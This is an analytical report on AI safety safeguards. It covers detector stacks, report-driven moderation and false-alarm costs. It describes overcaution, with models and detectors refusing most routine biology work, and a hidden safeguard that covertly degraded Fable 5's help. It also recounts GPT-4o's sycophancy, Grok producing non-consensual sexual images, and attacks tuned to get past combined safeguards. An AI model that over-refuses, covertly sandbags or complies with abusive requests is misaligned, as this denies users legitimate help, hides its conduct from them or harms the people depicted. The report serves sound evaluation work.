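When a language model was paired with a set of fixed rules, their mistakes were much closer to independent. The rules, which match particular patterns in the text of an action, missed 13.4% of harmful actions. Combined with one of the language models, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent. Using language models from different companies made little difference by comparison, so varying the detection method may matter more than varying the supplier.

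Yang also found that a better detector doesn't always make a better combination. Adding rules reduced the number of harmful actions that the rules missed by about a fifth, but a group of three language models already caught every additional action the new rules caught. The tests covered actions rather than chat answers, and nobody adapted attacks to the safeguards. The rules also missed more than half of the harmful actions in a field they weren't written for, and their independence is of little use when they catch so few.

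OpenAI's image results look more like those for the rules and language model than those for the two language models, because the two layers' misses are close to independent. In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 of 685 violating images and the prompt layer missed 156. If the misses were independent, about 20 images would have passed both layers (87 × 156 / 685), and the actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58. The layers may fail separately because one checks words and the other checks the picture.

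Text detectors are less likely to make different mistakes when they all read the same request. In Karne's study, 15 of the 21 pairs of detectors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. What detectors read may therefore matter more than how many there are.

### A stack under attack

These calculations become less reliable when an attacker adapts to the safeguards. Two detectors may have different weaknesses on ordinary requests, but an attacker can search for a request that gets past both.

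Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards, including probes, a separate language model and a system that tries several altered copies of a request. They applied the safeguards to two small open-weight models from 2023 and ran automated attacks on them separately and together. The figures here are for Vicuna-7B, the less well-protected of the two models.

None of the four pairs of safeguards the researchers assembled let through fewer attacks than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone. Six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. But the rate expected from separate tests of the safeguards was 47%, so more than half of the expected improvement disappeared when the researchers attacked the whole system.

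The seventh safeguard, the separate language model, provided nearly all the protection. It let through 3% of attacks by itself, and all seven safeguards together let through about 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A different kind of attack succeeded against this model 19% of the time, so its failure rate depends on the kind of attack.

The increase in false alarms was much clearer. On 100 harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones, the unprotected model refused 8%, the strongest safeguard raised this to 26%, and all seven safeguards together raised it to 83%. The combination rejected 23 requests that no safeguard had rejected by itself, because some safeguards changed the input to the model or to later safeguards.

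These numbers would probably differ for current products, which have stronger models and better detectors. The study is still good evidence that developers can't calculate a whole system's protection by multiplying the results for its parts.

Two safeguards can fail on the same requests without sharing a weakness, because some harmful answers may be easier to obtain from the model whichever safeguard is in place. Two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards in the study was clearly more correlated than that.

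The right fix depends on why detectors miss a request. If they have learned to look for blunt wording, the developer can retrain them, as Karne did. If it is hard to tell whether the request is harmful, more training examples may not help much. Yang estimated that shared difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess shared misses among language models, depending on the method.

### A measurement that would settle the matter

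The most useful figure would be a detector's recall on harmful outputs that the model produced. A developer could measure this by running its model privately without detectors and having people judge the answers. It could then run the detectors on the harmful answers, with thresholds set to a known false positive rate on ordinary traffic. Karne notes that checking which requests a model answers takes only a few thousand samples and an automated judge. Human judging would take more work, but it would avoid relying on automated labels, as the results from OpenAI, Karne, and Mishra and colleagues all partly do.

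The test should include the same requests in different wordings and enough harmful outputs to detect small miss rates. If a detector misses none of 300 harmful outputs, its true miss rate could still be about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs). Gemma answered only 12 of Karne's blunt requests, far too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. For weapons, where even one miss could be serious, a developer would need thousands of examples or deliberate attacks on the complete system.

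Developers should also publish how many harmful outputs got past every layer, not just each layer's recall. OpenAI's Images 2.0 card comes closest, because it shows the overlap between the prompt and image layers. But it uses only prompts designed to cause violations and gives no false positive rate, so the same recall could come from an accurate detector or one that blocks too much.

Measuring recall again whenever the model changes would show whether the drop in OpenAI's thinking mode is a general pattern. If recall on harmful outputs stays high as refusals improve, the two safeguards reinforce each other, and developers have a strong reason to run both. If recall keeps falling, developers that make their models safer will also have to retrain their detectors on the remaining failures, or they will lose much of the improvement.

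## Do reports arrive, and in time?

A report can prevent harm only if someone sees the output, recognises that it is harmful and takes the trouble to complain, and the developer acts in time. How likely this is depends mainly on who sees the output and whom it hurts.

| Who sees the output | Who is hurt | Example | Is a report likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user, who wanted it | Someone else, later | A weapon recipe | Hardly ever |
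| Only the user, who doesn't notice the harm | The user | Encouragement of a delusion | Rarely, and often late |
| The user and a few others | The person shown | A fake nude of a colleague | Only if that person finds out or a recipient objects |
| Thousands of strangers | The person shown | The same picture in a public feed | Yes, often within hours |

A user who wanted the harmful output has no reason to report it, and nobody else knows it exists. Indicator, a publication about online deception, cites an Internet Watch Foundation finding that people had used the app for Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Outsiders usually learn of such images only after someone shares them. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED magazine found dozens of sexualised fakes through public links to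 Grok's website. The site keeps users' creations private by default, so there were probably many more.

Users may not report harmful output if they like what they are reading. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots vs. two thirds of adults* (2026), from Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, found that both children and adults use chatbots for companionship. A lonely teenager may not object to a chatbot that agrees with everything. ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, and he complained to OpenAI only after he stopped believing it.

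A person shown in a fake image has the strongest motive to report it but is often the last to know about it. If the image circulates only among colleagues, the victim depends on one of them to speak up. On a public feed, any of thousands of strangers can report it.

### How many people report what they see

Surveys suggest that most people who come across harmful material don't report it. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, summarises a British survey of 6,529 children that Ofcom published in May 2026. Among 11- to 17-year-olds, 12% responded to harmful content by reporting it and 11% by blocking someone. Neither figure had changed much since new child safety duties took effect in July 2025.

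Before the Online Safety Act became law, Ofcom found that 67% of people aged 13 to 24 had come across potentially harmful content, but only about one in six reported it, according to Research Live's *One in six young people flag harmful content online*. Nearly a third of 13- to 17-year-olds hadn't reported something because they didn't think it was bad enough, according to About Manchester. *Understanding and improving how children report online harm* (2025), by the British child safety charity Internet Matters, also found that most children don't report harmful experiences to the platform.

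An older survey of adults by Ofcom and the ICO, the British data protection regulator, found that 45% had experienced some form of online harm and 21% had reported harmful content, so at most about half of those harmed had ever reported anything. This share is higher than the children's figures partly because the survey covered everything a person had ever experienced online.

All these surveys cover the internet in general, and reporting is probably rarer in private chats with an AI system.

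The size of the audience can make up for a low reporting rate. If n people see an item and each reports it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each viewer has a 12% chance of reporting a post (p = 12%), the chance of at least one report is 12% with one viewer, 72% with ten and 99% with 36. The real chance is lower if viewers assume somebody else has already complained, or if the audience came for that kind of material. Still, a post that thousands of people see will probably be reported, while a chatbot's answer to one person probably won't.

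Reports often don't lead to removal. According to the Lisbon Council's summary of Ofcom's latest survey, the share of children's reports that led to removal fell from 41% to 27% after the new duties took effect, while the share that led to a message promising to look into the matter rose from 13% to 27%. Some of the reported material may not have broken any rules. But if 12% of children report what they see and 27% of those reports succeed, only about 3% of these encounters end with the child getting the material removed.

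Faster review doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a moderator can review a report quickly and still make the wrong decision. In May 2026, the social network X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average, and 85% of them within 48 hours, according to Boston 25 News' *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down on terrorist and hate content*. By October, X had met its targets, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively X removed such posts, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content despite moderation speed improvements* (2026).

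### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The best example in favor of relying on users is an update that OpenAI withdrew within days. On April 25, 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users excessively. It praised bad ideas, validated doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. The update did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

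Users noticed the model's flattery over the weekend and shared examples online. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce it. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A typical detector would probably have missed this, because "That's a brilliant idea" is harmless in most conversations and nobody had written a policy against saying it too often. Users could see the pattern because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of them and the change affected many at once. OpenAI could also fix the whole problem by restoring one earlier model.

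However, user feedback had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, and later said this might have weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. People tend to rate a pleasant answer highly when they first read it. The complaints came from people who had thought about the praise and found it absurd, and a user who believed it was much less likely to complain. The episode therefore shows that reports can reveal a widespread fault, but not that they protect the people it affects most.

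### Millions of images on X

In late 2025, Grok began producing sexualised pictures of real people and posting them to a huge audience on X. The same company owns Grok and X, and Grok has its own account there. A user can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly in the same thread.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 images that Grok had posted between December 25 and January 1. About 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and most of those people were women. Bouchaud used an AI model to classify the images and checked 100 of them by hand.

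About 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Most were teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, and other users then asked Grok to sexualise them. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Of those that were replies, 97.5% came from someone other than the author of the original post. Many victims could therefore have found the altered picture under their own post, which made them more likely to complain than if it had been shared in private.

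Demand for Grok's images surged after Elon Musk, who controls xAI and X, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate each estimated how many were sexualised.

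| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| All images by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

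The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then had people check a selection. The Center also used AI to analyse its sample, which included 101 sexualised images of children. Scaling this up to all of Grok's images gives

101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000.

With only 101 images to go on, chance alone could put that estimate off by about a fifth in either direction.

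The Center's definition was broad, since a picture of someone in swimwear could count. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the analysis also didn't separate altered photos of real people from images Grok had invented. The number of people whose photos Grok sexualised without consent is therefore less certain than the totals suggest. But even the lower estimate is very large. Conger and colleagues compare it with the 43,000 sexual videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted at its peak in 2023.

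### Two weeks of complaints

Complaints reached X quickly. On January 2, India ordered it to remove unlawful content immediately, and France accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" material, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Conger and colleagues report that one woman told Grok on January 5 to delete a sexualised picture of her "immediately".

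X first responded officially on January 3, promising to remove illegal content and permanently suspend the accounts responsible. It said it would treat users who prompted Grok to make illegal content the same as users who uploaded it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) criticised the company for blaming users without changing Grok.

This policy was purely reactive and had little chance of keeping up while users could keep asking for more images. The lower estimate of 1.8 million images works out to about 200,000 a day. If each moderator could check one image a minute for eight hours a day, X would have needed more than 400 moderators working every day on Grok's sexualised images alone.

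On January 8, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Around January 14, X said the account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, noted that these guardrails came two weeks after the controversy began.

Removal was also incomplete. The Center found that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children it had identified were still visible in X posts a week or more later (Willis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images*). People could still open some of the "removed" pictures through separate web addresses. The sample contained about 100 images, but these were among the most clearly harmful, and the site was already under intense scrutiny. US law now requires platforms to remove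 certain intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but many people can see and copy a picture in that time.

### Did the restrictions hold?

After X announced the January restrictions, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by submitting clothed photos of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They often told Grok that the person hadn't consented, and sometimes that the person was a victim of abuse.

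Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January (82%) and 29 of 43 in late January (67%). In 17 of the 45 mid-January cases, the reporters had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. Grok rarely explained why it hadn't complied, and it described a request as inappropriate only seven times across both rounds.

The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. The reporters had not tried to disguise the requests, and other companies could block them, whether through refusals or detectors.

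After X introduced restrictions, Grok's public account produced fewer sexualised images, but its app and website still made them. Public complaints had led the company to fix the part of the product that the public could see. A victim might not see a picture made in the app until somebody shared it.

### The investigations and lawsuits

Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general began investigating the images. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26.

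Ofcom's case was still open in its October update. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and has not found that X broke the law. X had meanwhile fixed a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography.

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on November 23, 2026, under state consumer protection laws. They argue that the companies presented their products as safe while leaving out safeguards that other developers use. Virginia cites published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" as necessarily meaning that someone is underage, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers, Oregon and Virginia AGs argue* (2026). It also accuses the companies of failing to act promptly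 when users openly traded ways around Grok's limits.

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation and a court order to stop further violations. Both states want the companies to give up profits. *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X that can make sexualized AI deepfakes* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports this demand in Oregon's case. Announcing Oregon's lawsuit, Attorney General Dan Rayfield accused SpaceX of having "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards". The companies didn't respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. The lawsuits rely heavily on news reports, so they don't independently confirm what those reports say.

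The evidence suggests that weak refusals were the main cause. Grok accepted undisguised requests that its competitors declined, and the company greatly reduced the number of public images when it restricted what Grok's account would make. If Grok had declined most of the requests in December, X would have had far fewer images to remove. A detector that checked each picture before Grok posted it could have had much the same effect.

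Reports and public complaints mattered, because X might not have restricted Grok without them. But Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women before X restricted it, even though the conditions for reporting were unusually good. The images were public, victims were angry, and governments got involved within days.

### Meta's move towards reports

Meta has tried relying more on reports and less on proactive detection across Facebook and Instagram. This involved posts by people, not AI outputs, but it is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the effects of such a change.

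Until January 2025, Meta's automated systems looked for all kinds of rule violations. Meta then announced that the systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a report before acting. Meta explained the change by saying that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

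Meta reported that mistaken enforcement in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, prevalence, the share of content views that involve violating material, rose slightly on Facebook in two categories.

| Prevalence on Facebook | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
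| Violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% |

For bullying, that is about one more view in every 10,000. Meta attributed the increase to a spike in violating posts in March. It attributed the larger rise in violent content partly to more people sharing it and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes.

A company that removes fewer posts can make fewer mistakes without becoming more accurate. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is therefore a better measure. Meta reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. Its earlier estimate of one or two mistakes in ten implies 80–90%, so precision seems to have improved, though probably by less than the halving of mistakes suggests.

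Critics expected much worse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate calculated from Meta's figures that about 97% of enforcement in the affected areas had been proactive, covering about 277 million items a year. If Meta stopped looking for such posts and users reported only a few of them, most would stay up.

The small rise in prevalence counts against the most alarming reading of that calculation, but it isn't strong evidence that reports are an adequate substitute. Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct in the same month, so some posts that would have counted as violations in 2024 no longer did. The prevalence figures are also Meta's own, and an average over all views can hide a large increase in abuse of a small group.

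Facebook also has an audience that can report posts, which a private chatbot lacks, so the same change would probably go worse for a chatbot's developer. And Meta kept using automated systems to detect child sexual exploitation and terrorism, where waiting for a complaint would be hardest to defend.

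## How much harmless material is caught

Meta cut back its automated searches because they removed too many harmless posts. The problem is worse for a detector of very rare harms, because it checks an enormous number of harmless exchanges for every harmful one it finds.

### Why most flags are wrong

A hypothetical chatbot has one billion exchanges a day, of which 10,000 (1 in 100,000) are clearly harmful. A detector with a recall of 90% flags 9,000 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about one million harmless exchanges, so less than 1% of its flags are correct.

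The balance of correct and false flags depends on the base rate and on the detector's two rates:

correct flags / false flags = (harmful exchanges / harmless exchanges) × (recall / false positive rate).

In the example, that is 1/100,000 × 900, or nine correct flags for every 1,000 false ones. Raising recall to 100% would add only one more correct flag per 1,000 false ones. For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million. To show with 95% confidence that a detector has a rate that low, a developer would have to run it on more than 330,000 harmless exchanges with no false flags.

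A second check is usually more practical. For example, a slower, more thorough detector might recheck everything the first one flagged and keep 95% of the correct flags but only 1% of the false ones.

| Hypothetical day | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 10,000 | about 1 billion | |
| Flags from the first detector | 9,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Flags left after the second check | 8,550 | about 10,000 | 46% |

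The second check misses another 450 harmful exchanges, but it makes human review possible. If a reviewer reads one flagged exchange a minute for eight hours a day, the developer would need about 2,100 reviewers for the first detector's flags and 39 for those that remain after the second check.

The calculation assumes that the second check can clear harmless exchanges that the first detector flagged. Two detectors that react to the same alarming words would mostly flag the same exchanges, including the harmless ones. If the second check kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, precision would be about 4%.

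The second check also spares users. If the first detector blocked everything it flagged, a million people a day might lose an answer.

### OpenAI's detector for child abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new detector of CSAM in images. A model card describes a model's training, performance and limits. Unlike PhotoDNA, this detector estimates whether a new image shows abuse, and it separately flags images that may be AI-generated.

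OpenAI compared its new detector of child sexual abuse material with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new detector would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). An image flagged by the new detector would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

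That is a large improvement, but the comparison alone doesn't show what share of flags are correct. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 to catch the same 100, and precision would rise from 10% to 19%. If 400 of the 1,000 showed abuse, precision would rise from 40% to 77%. The result is also for uploads, and precision could differ on AI-generated images.

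Three companies that tried the detector early reported their own results, which Newsroom America summarises. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the detector caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

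These figures measure different things. The 72% is close to precision, but only for the detector's highest-confidence flags. The one-in-four figure may understate precision, since a reviewer can confirm a violation without banning anyone. The 90% is recall, which does not measure false alarms. Precision would differ between the companies even if they all used the same settings, because abusive images are more common on some services than on others.

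The detector's recall also varies between groups of children. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector's main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups in the model card. The cause is unknown, and the tags use US racial categories, which poorly capture how people look in a photo.

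Still, Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap, because other makers of CSAM detectors don't publish model cards and may have similar gaps. Tech Policy Press explains that a company choosing a detector usually can't find out how it works. Some vendors train their detectors on real abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with one that estimates age, which can miss abuse if the child's face is hidden. This combination might also flag a parent's bath-time photo, which contains both a child and nudity.

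With CSAM, the second check is usually a person. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI offers the detector free, but only to organisations that can review flagged images and report abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. The video company Runway says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that its staff review every flag. It sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025.

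### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to accept many false alarms. Its detectors passed most biology requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice each time. Anthropic admitted that the detectors would sometimes catch harmless requests, but its average of under 5% of sessions made the problem look small.

A false alarm does less harm if the request is passed to another model instead of refused, because the user still gets an answer. The older model was probably good enough for a student asking about cell division, but someone who had chosen Fable 5 for difficult research lost the abilities they wanted it for.

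Users complained immediately. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reported that the detectors had reacted to the first message sent by some customers and researchers, including the scientist Mike Famulare. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic said it was working to reduce the false alarms in biology and would give approved researchers access to Mythos 5 without those restrictions.

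The scientists' complaints are compatible with Anthropic's figure, because 5% is an average over all users. A programmer might go weeks without a flag while a virologist gets one in nearly every session. The figure also includes correct flags and counts whole sessions, so it isn't a false positive rate. In a session of 20 exchanges, a 0.26% chance of a flag on each exchange gives about a 5% chance of at least one, if flags are independent.

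Anthropic's August update cut biology blocks by about 85%. For the update, staff consulted experts and rewrote the detector's policy to describe harmless uses in more detail. In the company's tests, the retrained detector still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If it caught everything Anthropic still wanted to block, at most about 15 of every 100 biology requests diverted at launch needed diverting by the company's own standard.

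The remaining 15% includes legitimate work. After the update, people could ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

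The detectors on the later models still flag some harmless requests. On a help page that covers Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic says it is working towards "fewer false positives than there are today". The detectors check every request, and some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, get no answer from any model.

Reducing false alarms also reduces privacy. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability to be stored for 30 days, partly so that it can find and correct false positives. It has to keep harmless conversations to learn which ones its detectors wrongly flagged. The company says it logs all human access to the data and doesn't use the data for training.

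### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that worked without notifying the user. When a request seemed to involve developing an advanced language model, such as building systems to train one, Fable 5 still answered, but the safeguard made its help less effective. According to the model's system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal states or making small changes to the model itself. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

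Few people would have run into it, but critics objected to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that they felt a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. A visible false alarm is annoying, but the user can rephrase the question, complain or switch to another product. Someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer may blame their own work, and won't report an error they can't see. The developer then loses one of its few ways of discovering false positives.

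Anthropic reversed the decision after the backlash and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. In a statement that frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one "can be targeted more narrowly", with very few false positives. This implies that the visible version would wrongly flag more requests.

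The reasoning is plausible because a visible block gives an attacker feedback after every attempt, so the developer needs a wider margin around the requests it wants to stop. But Anthropic gave no measurements for the two versions, and the choice also saved it time, since a robust safeguard takes longer to build. Users who complained about hidden limits got a more transparent system, but probably also more interruptions.

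### Routine biology and concealed hazards

False alarms would be easier to accept if the same strict detectors reliably caught dangerous requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents doing biological research. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published studies and 46 "red-team" tasks, which look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard.

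One routine task is a request for molecules that would bind to a component of cobra venom, as in antivenom development. A red-team task is a request for help producing an unidentified protein. An agent can tell that the protein is toxic only by analysing the attached sequence file.

The researchers ran 16 combinations of models and agent software on every task three times, for a total of 5,136 runs. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than concealed hazards, and Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both.

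Most of the refusals came from the providers' detectors, before the model examined the task. With GPT-5.5, the detector blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%. Systems that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals mostly depended on the wording of the request, because words such as "pathogen" are common in legitimate papers, while the hazards were hidden in data files.

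The researchers also asked the agents to judge whether each task should go ahead. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 and Grok turned down between 14.5% and 19.6% of the tasks with a concealed hazard, up from 13% when simply asked to do the work. The gain was small, and the sample was also small because the detectors had again blocked many tasks first.

The difference between the results on routine and red-team tasks is partly due to the study's design, because the experts wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning words, which many routine tasks contain. The researchers also don't consider the routine tasks perfectly safe, so a cautious developer could defend some of those refusals. American Wetware and LatchBio, the companies behind the study, have an interest in biologists being able to use AI freely. The study is good evidence that detectors can be both strict and easy to get past,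 but it can't show how often they wrongly block biologists in ordinary use.

*RefusalBench* (2026) separately tested 19 models with prompts built from public databases of drug targets and of proteins linked to pathogens. It scored models partly on Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. A model that refuses at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh for how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

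Grok's result suggests that a system can separate harmless from risky biology fairly well when the danger is visible in the request. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* similarly found that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests. So a high refusal rate isn't evidence of safety by itself, and better training could remove some false alarms.

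### Six open detectors

The BioSecBench-Refusal results combine several safeguards, because outsiders can't see which part of a company's system blocked a request. LatchBio therefore tested six openly available detectors individually on 33 red-team and 40 routine tasks. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* gives both error rates for four of them. The last column divides recall by the false positive rate, as in the formula for flags.

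| Detector | Hazards caught | Routine tasks refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | 0.9 |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | 0.7 |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | 24% | more than 50% | under 0.5 |

In the hypothetical chatbot, this ratio was 900, and most flags were still wrong. A ratio of 1 means that a flag gives no information about whether a task is harmful. Three of these detectors had ratios below 1 on these tasks, so a task they flagged was more likely to be harmless than one picked at random.

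The reasons the detectors gave were often wrong too. Llama Guard 4 applied its mass-casualty weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and only 3 times to concealed hazards. Qwen3Guard labelled a project to control malaria through mosquito genetics "Sexual Content". The detectors most often refused tasks that named a disease or hazard, including malaria, Salmonella and Ebola.

The test was difficult for the detectors, most of which had no detailed biosecurity policy to follow. They were built to read ordinary text but were given long genetic sequences, and one of them, WildGuard, sometimes responded by repeating nonsense. With so few tasks, a ratio of 0.9 is also hard to distinguish from 1. But if a company added one of these detectors to a biology product to stop weapons work, it would mostly block harmless work by the company's own customers.

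### Who bears the wrong blocks

False alarms fall mainly on people whose ordinary work resembles harmful activity. In biology, these are researchers who study dangerous organisms to stop them. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who co-wrote BioSecBench-Refusal, described his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". If detectors react to disease names, they disrupt work on malaria or Ebola more than work on baldness, and patients may eventually be worse off.

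Access programmes for vetted users help people who can prove who they are and what they do. A university laboratory can apply more easily than a student, an independent researcher or a small company in a country where the developer has few contacts. These programmes therefore reduce the number of harmless requests that are wrongly blocked, but the remaining errors may mostly affect people with less influence.

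Hate speech detectors have a different bias. They can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of hate, which penalises people who write about their own lives. To correct this in its 2024 moderation model, OpenAI wrote sentences with a gap and filled each gap with either a group, such as "Latino", or an object, such as "black blanket". Each sentence was hateful with the group and harmless with the object, so the detector had to learn what the whole sentence meant.

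Adding 69,000 such examples raised an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score, AUPRC, averages precision across different levels of recall, and a perfect detector gets 1. Even with the added examples, that version still produced many false alarms, many misses or some of both.

### Child abuse images and disputed speech

A developer can decide how many false alarms to accept by comparing the cost of a wrong block, B, with the cost of a missed harm, M. Blocking does more good than harm when the probability that the item is harmful is above

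B / (B + M).

If missing a harmful item is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how bad each mistake is, which is a value judgement and can't be calculated from the formula.

For CSAM, M is very large. The images are illegal to possess in most countries, and as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, the child is victimised again each time someone sees them. A user whose picture is wrongly withheld usually loses a few seconds and is annoyed. If M is 1,000 to 1, even the first detector in the hypothetical example would be good enough to block on its own, although more than 99% of its flags were wrong. By the same reasoning, preventing CSAM could alone justify the extra refusals in GPT-4o's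 image generator, even though they more than doubled wrongly rejected requests.

Wrongly accusing a user is a far more serious mistake than wrongly blocking an image. OpenAI says that its reports to NCMEC may include information about the user, and that NCMEC passes reports to the police. An innocent parent could be investigated over a family photo. So a developer can reasonably block an image on weak evidence, but should have a person confirm that it shows abuse before reporting anyone.

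For disputed speech, B and M are much closer. Answering a question about a massacre or a contested election may offend somebody, but refusing withholds information from everyone who asks. After the second check in the example, only 46% of the remaining flags are correct, so blocking still wouldn't be justified if the two mistakes are equally bad.

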